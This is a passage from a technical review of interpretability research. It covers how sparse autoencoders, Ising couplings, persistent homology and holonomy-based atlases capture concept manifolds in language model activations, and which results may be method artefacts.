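where the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how features i and j affect each other's chances. With only two features and both h values at zero, the odds that the states match are e²ᴶ to 1. A coupling of 0.5 makes a match 2.7 times as likely as a mismatch, and a coupling of −0.5 does the opposite.

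A coupling of zero means that two features are independent once the states of all the others are known. The advantage over simple correlation is that coupling excludes indirect links between features. If A is often active with B, and B with C, then A and C will be correlated, but their coupling is zero if the link runs entirely through B. This correction works only when B is in the dictionary. Two features that are active together because of a topic that no feature represents can still have a nonzero coupling.

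Negative couplings don't prove that there is a curve either. Features for different dog breeds would rarely be active together and would have negative couplings, even if the breeds had no natural order. After grouping features by the size of their couplings, ignoring the sign, the researchers therefore test whether the activities within each group vary mainly along a few directions.

### A test with known shapes

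To see when each arrangement appears, the researchers generated data from known shapes. They made six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat discs and line segments. They scaled these 48 shapes to a common size and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. They trained autoencoders with 512 features on two million of these points, varying the number of features that could be active at once from 3 to 25.

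To measure capture, they chose a few features for each shape and calculated how much of that shape's contribution those features could rebuild. The score was highest with about four active features. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared features and each shape broke up. With many more, redundant features were active at every point, which caused dilution.

The best score can't mean that the features capture the shapes completely. Judging by the shapes' formulas, four shapes together need 10 or 11 directions on average, so four active features can't rebuild them all exactly. The Ising couplings were easiest to read with more active features, roughly 8 to 16. At that setting, the couplings formed clear blocks that matched the true shapes, and decoding each block separately reproduced its shape.

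The test is also easier than the real problem in one respect. The 48 shapes need about 126 directions in total, so they almost fit in 128 dimensions without sharing directions. But researchers generally expect a language model to store far more concepts than it has dimensions.

### Dilution in Llama

In the same study, the researchers then examined layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of autoencoder, most with 32,768 or 65,536 features, on 500 million tokens of text. They gave the model sentences in which one concept varied, such as 150 temperatures, 199 years or 420 combinations of a time and a day. Each point was the activation at the last token. The weekdays formed a circle, the years a helix, and the colours a bowl-like surface.

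None of the autoencoder types captured these shapes compactly. As the researchers added features, the share of the variation reconstructed kept growing well past k features before it levelled off. Their greedy selection, which added the best next feature each time, may not find the smallest possible set. But other evidence also points to dilution, because individual features responded to overlapping stretches of a concept and their responses rose and fell smoothly. Goodfire, where many of the researchers work, published a summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, which shows a feature for cold weather at one end of the temperature curve and a feature for extreme heat at the other.

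The stretches were not always continuous. On the helix of years, some features responded to the decade, while others responded to the final digit and so were active for one year in every ten. A final-digit feature is hard to interpret alone, but together with the decade features it identifies a year.

Groups of features seem more stable than the individual features in them. Across the different autoencoders, individual decoder directions matched only weakly, but the features' activities on the points of one manifold matched strongly. This helps to explain why retraining an autoencoder can give a different dictionary that still captures the shape, since features can divide up the same curve in many ways.

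### Which features belong together?

In the Llama experiments, the researchers knew which concept they were looking for. Finding an unknown manifold requires grouping the features first, and Engels and colleagues did this by decoder direction. The later study compared that choice with four alternatives:

- conditional co-activation, how often one feature is active given that another is
- the Pearson correlation between the strengths of two features
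- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two features are active together with how often chance would produce it
- Ising couplings

Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the groups most clearly. Decoder similarity and Pearson correlation failed to recover them.

This test is very small, with the three best features for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and so only nine pairs that belong together. The researchers judged the result by looking for blocks in a grid of similarities. The way they selected features may also have lowered the decoder similarity within each manifold. If they picked the three features greedily, as in their earlier experiment, each choice favoured a direction that the previous ones had not covered, so the three would tend to point in different directions.

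Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle using decoder similarity, so the method can work. The three dictionaries from the rotating-object example show why it works in some cases and not others.

| Features around the circle | Cosine similarity of neighbours | Are neighbours ever active together? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.71 | No |

A graph that links features with a cosine similarity above 0.5 joins the group of eight features into a ring but leaves the groups of three and four unconnected. Linking features that are active together connects the groups of three and four but not the eight. Ising couplings can link the features in all three groups, because the eight features exclude one another, which gives them strong negative couplings, and these also count as links.

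In a graph built on decoder similarity, such as the later GPT-2 graph in the previous section, an edge is therefore reasonable evidence that two features are variants of each other. The lack of an edge doesn't reliably show that they belong to different structures, because one manifold can be scattered over several parts of the graph. The graph's shape may also differ from the shape that the inputs form.

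The researchers also ran the Ising method on a Llama autoencoder without specifying what to find. It recovered groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They still call recovery after training "possible but unreliable", because features that respond to several things obscure the pattern of co-activation. Goodfire adds in its summary that grouping the features of a finished autoencoder is probably not the most efficient approach, and that it is developing designs meant to find manifolds directly.

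### Searching for loops with persistent homology

Persistent homology could replace manual inspection of the plots. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, which describes a project called PersLens, tried this on GPT-2. Like Engels and colleagues, PersLens clustered the features by decoder direction and rebuilt the token activations from each cluster. It then reduced each cloud of activations to 20 dimensions, computed its loops, and gave it a ring score that is high when one loop clearly outlasts the others.

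The method did not recover the circles of weekdays, months or years. Several clusters had low p-values, but these came from comparing each cluster's score with the scores of the other clusters. In such a comparison, about 5 per cent of clusters will have p-values below 0.05, even if none contains a meaningful circle. For example, one cluster that passed on both versions of the score responded mostly to the beginnings of documents, and many of its top tokens were the letter "E".

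The author suggests two causes: a sample of only one million tokens, and an autoencoder that someone else had trained. The small sample is the more convincing cause, because Engels and colleagues also used ready-made autoencoders for GPT-2. The cone shape could also contribute, because a loop around a cone can shrink to a point at the tip. A cloud that includes weakly activating tokens near the tip may therefore have no lasting loop. Keeping only the most strongly activating tokens, or scaling every point to the same distance from the tip, would leave the ring.

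The clouds probably never contained these circles, so the failure doesn't show that persistent homology can't find them. A fairer test would start with the clusters from the original study and check whether their ring scores stand out.

### Does the model use the circle?

A shape in the activations may have no effect on what the model does. GPT-2 has the weekday circle, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" correctly. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered 31 and 29 correctly, so Engels and colleagues used these models to test whether the circle affects the answers. They moved the activation at the weekday token to another day's position on the circle and replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a question about the other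 day.

This shows that later layers use the circle to identify the day in the question, but not that the model finds the answer by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition instead. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from such questions into unrelated addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, sometimes with an extra 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and it never answered with a month. The circle was present at the token that names the month or day, but at the final token it appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition at layer 18.

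Steering experiments test whether the curve between the days also matters. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven possible answers at layer 28 of 32 in the same model. They then moved the activation from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. The most likely answer passed through the days in order when the activation followed the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours when it moved in a straight line.

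They also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model normally produces. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line, and the ratios were similar for months, letters and ages. The study of Llama's manifolds reports comparable results at layer 19, where moving along the temperature curve smoothly changed the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot".

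This is good evidence that the arrangement of the days affects the output. It is weaker evidence for the curve itself, because any curve fitted through the average activations for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday must pass through Wednesday's average. The curve has to be tested at points between the averages.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the gaps between days on the circle and found little in them. When they steered around the circle at layer 2, the output changed very little near each day and quickly between days. The change was smooth only when they steered at layer 28, near the output, where few layers remain to alter the signal.

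Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours in Mistral 7B. Gupta and colleagues saw such shifts too, but the largest for clock times was about 6°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane moved it by one to two hours. Sentences expressing uncertainty between two days produced points closer to the centre of the circle, but still in line with one of the days.

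In ordinary web text, the points for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the surrounding words shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, seven separate clusters remained.

A barcode could easily hide this difference. Seven points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 have a loop that lasts from r = 0.87 to r = 1.95, even though no points lie between them. A densely sampled circle also has one long bar, from near 0 to about 1.73. The two differ in their components, because the seven points stay separate until r = 0.87, while the densely sampled circle becomes connected near r = 0.

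Weekdays may be an unusually poor case for finding a continuous curve, since there are only seven and each has its own word. Gupta and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on a concept that varies continuously, such as colour.

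## Can local maps of activations be joined into one consistent atlas?

A sparse autoencoder uses the same decoder directions throughout activation space, whereas an atlas in the geometric sense gives each region its own coordinates.

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, formally defines a chart, the basic unit of such an atlas. He assumes that a layer's activations lie on a smooth k-dimensional manifold. A chart is an open region of this manifold together with a map, smooth in both directions, that gives each point in the region k coordinates. In experiments, the region is usually a cluster of activations, and the coordinates are positions along straight axes through the cluster.

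Where two charts overlap, each shared point has two sets of coordinates, and a transition map converts one set into the other. If we carry a direction from chart to chart around a closed loop, it may come back turned, and the overall turn is called the loop's holonomy.

### A trip around three charts

Suppose charts A, B and C are two-dimensional and each overlaps the other two. A direction starts at 0° in chart A, and each transition rotates it.

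| Step | First loop | Angle | Second loop | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | +30° | 30° | +30° | 30° |
| B to C | +40° | 70° | +40° | 70° |
| C to A | +20° | 90° | −70° | 0° |

In the first loop, no direction can be defined consistently across all three charts. A direction at angle a in chart A would be at a + 30° in B, a + 70° in C and a + 90° back in A, instead of a. In the second loop, the direction returns to A unchanged, so turning the axes of B by 30° and those of C by 70° would make all three sets of axes agree.

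The same adjustment in the first loop removes the first two rotations but leaves a 90° rotation in the last transition, because turning a chart's axes only moves the rotation from one transition to another.

With more dimensions, a loop can rotate some directions and leave others unchanged, just as a spinning globe leaves its axis in place. So even when a loop has holonomy, some directions can still be used consistently across every chart.

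Holonomy is also different from the holes that persistent homology counts. Three charts arranged in a ring surround a hole even if a direction carried around the ring returns unchanged. No loop on the surface of a ball surrounds a hole, but the surface's curvature produces holonomy. *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks* (2026) uses the standard result that, on a sphere of radius 1, carrying a direction around a triangle turns it by an angle, in radians, equal to the triangle's area. For example, a triangle from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator and back to the pole has area π/2, so the direction turns by 90°.

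### An atlas of Llama's activations

The atlas that Javidnia built for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct uses layer 16, where each activation has 3,072 numbers. The data are about 200,000 tokens from Wikipedia, other web pages and computer code. The method has five steps:

1. **Charts.** Divide the activations into 128 clusters and link each cluster to the six with the nearest centres.
2. **Axes.** Use PCA to find the 32 main directions of variation in each cluster.
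3. **Overlaps.** For each linked pair, collect the tokens whose two nearest cluster centres are those of the pair. Skip pairs with fewer than 256 such tokens.
4. **Transitions.** Fit a linear map from the tokens' coordinates in one chart to their coordinates in the other, then take the closest rotation or reflection, Q.
5. **Reference.** Calculate a second rotation or reflection, P, that lines up the two sets of axes directly, without using the tokens in the overlap.

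The shearing score measures how much Q and P disagree:

shearing = ‖Q − P‖ / (2√k)

Here k is 32, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For holonomy, Javidnia combines Q and P for each transition into a "defect", PᵀQ, which applies Q and then undoes P. He multiplies the defects around a loop to get a matrix H and compares it with I, the matrix that changes nothing:

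holonomy = ‖H − I‖ / √(2k)

If H turned every direction by the same angle θ, the score would be √(1 − cos θ), so a 90° turn would score 1.

The largest connected group has 90 charts and 173 transitions. Linking 90 charts without forming a loop takes 89 transitions, and each of the other 84 completes one loop. The average shearing score was 0.20. The average holonomy was 0.554, which is the score that turning every direction by about 46° would give.

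| Model and setting | Average holonomy |
|---|---|
| Llama, layer 4 | 0.668 |
| Llama, layer 12 | 0.430 |
| Llama, layer 16 | 0.554 |
| Llama, layer 16, keeping only the most reliable transitions | 0.456 |
| Llama, layer 16, random axes in every chart | 1.002 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, layer 16 | 0.690 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 0.546 |

The Llama average varied little with the settings, staying between 0.537 and 0.576 for 64 to 256 clusters and 16 or 32 axes. Javidnia concludes that a single dictionary of features can fail to describe a layer consistently across contexts.

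A third score, jamming, measures how crowded each chart is with active features. In Llama, jamming correlated with interference between features (0.63), but the correlation was close to zero in Qwen and Gemma.

### Does the score measure a twist?

The holonomy score measures disagreement between two ways of matching the charts, so it depends on the choice of P. A high score therefore doesn't directly show that the fitted transitions twist. The score can also be zero when they do twist. If Q and P both rotate by 30°, 40° and 20° in the three-chart example, each defect does nothing, but the transitions together still turn a direction by 90°. Javidnia acknowledges that the score depends on P and adds that holonomy here does not prove that any underlying continuous structure is topologically twisted.

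The score can also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. A defect carries a direction to the next chart and back, so it is written in the first chart's axes. Multiplying defects from different charts therefore mixes different sets of axes. For example, defects of 20° and −20° in two charts cancel out. But PCA doesn't determine which end of an axis is positive, and flipping one axis in the second chart turns its −20° into 20°, making the total 40°. Javidnia's proof that holonomy doesn't depend on the axes treats each defect as a map from one chart to the next, but PᵀQ maps a chart back to itself. The average may not be affected much, since repeating the later steps with five random seeds gave averages between 0.545 and 0.558.

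### How much of the holonomy is noise?

Fitted transitions always contain some error, and the errors accumulate around a loop. If each transition is typically off by 10° in either direction, a loop of three will typically be off by about 17° and a loop of twelve by about 35°. The holonomy score is never negative, so averaging over many loops doesn't cancel these errors, and even an atlas with no twist would have a positive average score.

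Testing the central claim therefore requires a baseline for noise alone. One could run the full method on artificial data with no twist but the same amount of scatter and the same number of tokens in each overlap. Javidnia does not report such a baseline.

Javidnia's random axes scored almost exactly what completely random rotations would. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026), which measures holonomy in a different kind of atlas, notes that ‖I − H‖² averages 2k for such a rotation, which is a score of about 1 on Javidnia's scale. The PCA axes are clearly more consistent than random ones, but the comparison doesn't show whether 0.554 is more than noise would produce.

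Javidnia also resampled the tokens in the overlaps. For one loop, the score fell from 0.486 with 256 tokens per overlap to 0.445 with 4,000. For one transition, shearing fell from 0.074 with 256 tokens to 0.040 with 2,736. Small samples inflate both scores. Resampling shows how stable a score is but can't show what an untwisted atlas would score. Another transition scored about 0.70 for shearing in these tests, which is hard to reconcile with the maximum of 0.37 reported for the whole atlas.

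*Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* makes a stricter comparison. Its atlas is based on relations between facts, each expressed in several paraphrases. The holonomy was far from that of random rotations, but it was indistinguishable from the result of randomly reassigning paraphrases within each relation. The study attributes part of the holonomy to small samples and finds no detectable dependence on the particular facts in any model. The atlases differ, so this doesn't refute Javidnia's result, but it shows why differing from random rotations is not enough.

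Other studies measure holonomy in ways that don't test his atlas. *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* (2026), by Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, uses small loops of inputs, such as a handwritten digit shifted in four steps that return it to its starting position. They describe the result as local and dependent on how the loop is built. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) examines planes spanned by pairs of SAE features in Gemma, with planes spanned by random directions as a floor. Its subtitle includes the phrase "a preregistered reversal", which suggests the result went against the prediction.

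As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated Javidnia's atlas. His own tests on Qwen and Gemma are useful, but they use the same method and would share any bias in it.

### A feature as a family of directions

*Semantic Sections* (Javidnia, 2026) proposes a different definition of a feature for cases where no single direction works in every chart. A semantic section is a family of directions, one for each chart in a connected group, linked by the transitions between charts. In the second loop of the three-chart example, the directions at 0° in A, 30° in B and 70° in C form a consistent section.

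To find sections, Javidnia starts with one axis in one chart and carries it through the transitions for up to eight steps. Where several routes reach the same chart, he averages the directions they bring. He then removes charts where the directions match poorly and sorts the remaining sections into four types:

- **Globalizable:** the section includes at least one loop, and its directions return nearly unchanged.
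- **Twisted:** the directions match well between neighbouring charts but return noticeably turned.
- **Tree-local:** the directions match well, but the section contains no loop.
- **Fragile:** everything else, including sections that cover too few charts.

He tried 512 starting directions per model, all at layer 16, and merged near-duplicates.

| Model | Globalizable | Twisted | Tree-local | Fragile |
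|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 | 4 | 8 | 40 |

A tree-local section is weak evidence of consistency because only one route leads to each chart, so a direction carried there can't be checked against a second route. One such section in Qwen covers 15 charts with almost no mismatch. Gemma's largest globalizable section is more informative because it covers 23 charts and contains nine independent loops.

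A section is classed as globalizable if its average mismatch is below 0.35, equivalent to a turn of about 20°, and as twisted if it is above. Llama had one of each, scoring 0.320 (about 18°) and 0.375 (about 22°). Neither the scores nor the counts come with an estimate of the noise, so a difference this small is no reason to treat the two sections as different kinds of feature.

Javidnia mainly argues that comparing directions by cosine similarity fails to show that a section is one feature. In Gemma's 14 globalizable sections, only 2.6 per cent of the 1,221 pairs of local directions had a similarity of at least 0.5. The sections "recover" every pair, but only because the test counts two directions as the same feature if they belong to the same section. The low similarities are equally compatible with transitions that link unrelated directions. Javidnia identifies the sections by chart numbers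 and scores instead of by the texts that activate them. Checking whether texts from different charts in a section share a subject would test the proposal more directly.

The definition also ignores the sign of a direction, so a 180° turn counts as no change. A direction that runs from cold to hot would count as the same as one that runs from hot to cold.

### Regions without transitions

Local regions can be useful even if nobody joins them together. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe each activation by the region it falls in and its position within that region:

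x ≈ μ + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z₁₀w₁₀

The vector μ is the region's centre, the vectors w are its ten directions of variation, and the numbers z are the activation's position along them. The method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), learns the regions and their directions together. An activation near a boundary can belong partly to several regions. The model doesn't match directions in one region to directions in the next, so there is no holonomy to measure.

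Shafran and colleagues fitted 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions cover a broad subject, such as film genres, while others are narrow. One covers the word "National", and within it one direction promotes words about sport and another words about committees and congresses. Concepts often extend over several regions. For 61 per cent of 670 regions, at least one of the three nearest neighbours had the same theme. This resembles dilution in sparse autoencoders, except that a concept is split across regions instead of directions.

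One comparison of MFA with SAEs tests how well they locate information in activations. In each test, the method tries to find the part of an activation that carries a particular fact. That part is then replaced to check whether the model's answer changes as expected. The four facts are the continent, language and country associated with a named entity, and the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. DAS learns where to look from labelled examples of each fact.

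| Model | Fact | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer position | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 70.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 56.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
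| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position | 65.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% |

MFA beat the SAEs on every test, by 4 to 15 percentage points. Part of this advantage may be because Shafran and colleagues fitted MFA to the benchmark's own training examples.

A further test on Gemma used only the region centres, without the local directions. Accuracy on the three geographical facts hardly changed, but accuracy on answer position fell from 80 to 39 per cent. Knowing the region was enough for the geographical facts, whereas answer position also depended on where the activation lay within its region.

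In the steering experiments, an activation was moved part of the way towards a region's centre, and the model then continued the words "I think that". A language model scored how well each continuation matched the intended concept and how fluent it was. In Gemma, the median score was roughly twice as high with region centres as with SAE features. In Llama it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

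Moving towards a centre also removes part of the original activation, while SAE steering adds a direction and keeps the rest. Losing that part does little harm after such a short opening, but it might do more when the model has to continue a longer text consistently.

These results support using local regions but do not show whether the regions fit into one atlas. A researcher could test whether joining them matters by fitting transitions between neighbouring regions, carrying a steering direction from one region to the next, and checking whether it still has the same effect.

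### Holonomy in graphs of features

Javidnia's charts are groups of inputs, whereas Carlsson's essay *Feature Geometry, Topology, and Holonomy in Wide Data* proposes measuring holonomy on groups of features. The method starts with a Mapper graph of the features. Each node would have its own coordinate system, and each edge would have a rule for translating between the systems of the two nodes it joins. If translating coordinates all the way around a loop changed them, the features' local meanings would not fit into one global dictionary.

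The essay reports no experiments or data, and it doesn't specify how to choose the coordinates or fit the translations. The obvious way to fit a translation is to use the features two nodes share, but there may be too few of them. Fitting a rotation in ten dimensions takes about ten shared features, while the Ball Mapper graphs in Yan and Liu's tool have at most five features per node by default.

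Another problem is that the loops are in a graph of features, but the essay describes the result as a difference between "two routes through context space". Contexts are rows of the activation matrix and features are columns, so a twist among the features need not correspond to any route through the contexts. An experiment could look for both the twist and the route by measuring how a feature's effect on the output changes along a series of real texts that begins and ends in the same context.

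## How can one tell structure in the network from an artefact of the method?

Small errors can add up around a loop of charts and give an untwisted atlas a high holonomy score. Barcodes, Mapper graphs and feature maps have similar weaknesses. A loop or branch can come from the network, but also from noise, the choice of inputs, the settings of a program or the training of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Any of the last four can also hide a shape that is there.

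### Noise in many dimensions

Persistent homology is stable, meaning that moving every point slightly changes the barcode only slightly. This guarantee helps little in a layer with thousands of neurons, because small errors in every coordinate together move each point a long way.

Suppose that points lie on a circle of radius 1 in a 4,096-dimensional space, and that every coordinate of every point also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise moves each point by about 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2, which is more than the circle's diameter. It also pushes the points away from one another. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, derive the expected result:

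average squared distance = δ² + 2σ²d

where δ is the distance without noise, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of dimensions. Here 2σ²d is about 20.5.

| Angle between two points on the circle | Distance without noise | Average squared distance with noise | Typical distance with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0° | Near 0 | 20.5 | 4.53 |
| 60° | 1 | 21.5 | 4.63 |
| 120° | 1.73 | 23.5 | 4.85 |
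| 180° | 2 | 24.5 | 4.95 |

Without noise, a densely sampled circle has a loop that lasts from near 0 to 1.73. With noise, the loop lasts from about 4.53 to 4.85, less than a fifth as long. Individual distances also vary by about 0.05 around the values in the table, which creates short loops unrelated to the circle. Damrich and colleagues count no loop as detected unless at least one lasts until r reaches 1.25 times the value at which that loop started, and the noisy circle's loop ends at only 1.07 times its starting value.

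Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*. If the number of points stays fixed while the number of noisy dimensions grows, the bars for loops start later and later but don't keep getting longer, and the barcode moves further from the true one.

This noise represents everything in the activations that is unrelated to the shape. It isn't measurement error, because a trained network normally gives the same activations each time it processes the same input. Sentences about Tuesday, for example, also differ in subject, length and grammar. Such variation is often concentrated in fewer directions, which can make the shape harder to detect. If the same total variation were spread over only 50 directions, squared distances would vary randomly by about 4, as much as the whole range that the circle produces.

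This problem is worst for input clouds when the distance is Euclidean, because each point has one coordinate per neuron. Decoder directions have a related problem, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. Most pairs are therefore about equally far apart, and only the nearest neighbours are informative. Correlations between neurons are less affected by random error, because they become more accurate with more inputs. With 2,000 independent inputs, the typical error in the correlation between two unrelated neurons is about 0.02.

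### Distances that tolerate noise

Damrich and colleagues compared Euclidean distance with twelve alternatives, using 1,000 points from each of several known shapes in up to 50 dimensions. For a shape with one loop, the score was the difference in length between the two longest bars, divided by the length of the longest, so bars of 0.9 and 0.3 score 0.67. On the circle in 50 dimensions, the score for Euclidean distance fell to zero when the noise level σ reached about 0.2.

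The best methods start by joining each point to its nearest neighbours. This helps because noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so points that were close on the circle tend to remain among each other's nearest neighbours. Two distances on the resulting graph worked especially well:

- Effective resistance is based on the average number of steps that a random walker needs to get from one point to the other and back, with a correction for how many neighbours each point has.
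- Diffusion distance compares where two random walkers are likely to be after a fixed number of steps, one having started from each point.

Both distances depend on many routes, so one stray edge across the circle has little effect. Naitzat and colleagues' shortest-route distance is more sensitive to such an edge, because it can shorten many routes. In these tests, shortest-route distances were only modestly better than Euclidean distance.

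The two methods do not solve every case. On a torus, effective resistance did no better than Euclidean distance and diffusion distance did worse, although both improved with denser sampling. The researchers also tested the distances on six single-cell gene-activity datasets with known cycles, and effective resistance and diffusion distance had the highest scores overall. However, when the researchers examined which cells formed the longest loops, some of those loops were implausible. The points around a loop therefore still need to be examined even when its bar is long.

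Hiraoka and colleagues suggest projecting the points onto their main directions of variation and rescaling those directions. In the example above, keeping two directions would remove nearly all the noise, because the circle has a variance of 0.5 along each of its two directions and the noise has only 0.0025. But Damrich and colleagues found that the projection works well only if one knows how many directions to keep, and that the rescaling did not consistently help. The main directions may also represent something other than the structure one is looking for, such as the strength of activation in GPT-2's weekday cluster.

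### The choice of inputs

The choice of inputs most directly affects an input cloud, where a missing input is a missing point. It also changes neurons' activation profiles, and so the distances between neurons. In the rotating-object example, neurons A and B are uncorrelated over the eight photographs, so their distance in the functional graph is 1. Over only the photographs at 0°, 45° and 90°, A's activation falls from 1 to 0 while B's rises from 0 to 1, so their correlation is −0.89 and their distance is 0.11. Someone with only these three photographs would conclude that the two neurons carry almost the same information.

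The activation profiles of learned features have the same weakness. Decoder directions avoid it, but they depend on the text used to train the autoencoder.

### Settings in Mapper and UMAP

Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues measure how much a Mapper graph changes when some of the data are missing (*A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms*, 2019). They divide the points into equal parts and run Mapper repeatedly with the same settings, leaving out a different part each time. For each pair of runs, they match the clusters as closely as possible and calculate the share of points present in both runs whose clusters still differ. The average share is the instability of those settings.

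They tested this on 5,000 noisy points from two circles, one inside the other. The clustering joined points less than ε apart. At ε = 0.06 and 0.09, the graph showed both circles, and instability fell as small false fragments disappeared. Instability rose sharply just above 0.1, where the inner circle began to lose detail, and again near 0.32, where it vanished. It rose again near 0.45, as the two circles merged. Peaks in instability therefore marked the values of ε where the graph's structure changed.

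A stable Mapper graph can still be wrong. In a second experiment, Belchí and colleagues varied the number of intervals from 2 to 22. With few intervals, the inner circle appeared as a cluster without a loop, even at some local minima of instability. They advise examining instability over the whole range of settings. *Topological Data Analysis for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Customer Segmentation* (2025) uses a similar score to choose Mapper settings for banking data.

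A UMAP map depends heavily on how many neighbours the program considers for each point. *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the program, shows that a low number can turn chance variation into apparent structure, even when the points are spread evenly through a solid cube. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) deals with this by redrawing its map of about 260,000 token sequences many times, using from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 neighbours. The researchers dismissed any pattern that did not appear in every version. This strict rule may also discard small clusters that are real but blur together when the number is high.

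UMAP's results also depend on the starting layout, which it normally calculates from the data. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) found that random starting positions gave much worse layouts, which were consistently poor across runs. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) reports that clusters often fail to form from a random start, or appear in a different orientation each time. Agreement between several UMAP runs is weak evidence for a pattern, since the runs may share a starting layout or contain the same error.

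Settings can distort any cloud, but feature clouds are especially vulnerable because researchers often select features before drawing them. By default, Yan and colleagues' tool keeps a feature only if the similarity between its written explanation and a chosen concept is above 0.5. Changing this threshold changes which points are included, as well as the graph.

### Different dictionaries from the same network

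Feature clouds also depend on how the SAE was trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of features were shared across seeds. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than those using TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.

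The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds can also depend on its width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first and found that features from a large dictionary often split into combinations of features from a smaller one. They conclude that researchers should either find another way to identify basic units or choose a width that suits the task.

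In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to examine which features change from one autoencoder to another. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder's dictionary if some decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries. About 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

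Removing some of the stable features damaged the model's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. About 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training. An L1 penalty reduced the share to 0.3 per cent, but the autoencoder then explained 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at similar sparsity.

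An unstable feature can still be part of real structure in the network. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* argues that different sets of features can tile the same manifold. In the rotating-object example, one dictionary could have features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. The nearest directions in the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none of the features would count as reappearing. Yet both dictionaries reconstruct all eight inputs exactly, so the reconstructions form the same ring.

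Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this kind of ambiguity. The main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also described the unstable features in other dictionaries well. They then created artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared plane is enough to produce unstable features, although they don't claim that it explains all the unstable features in GPT-2.

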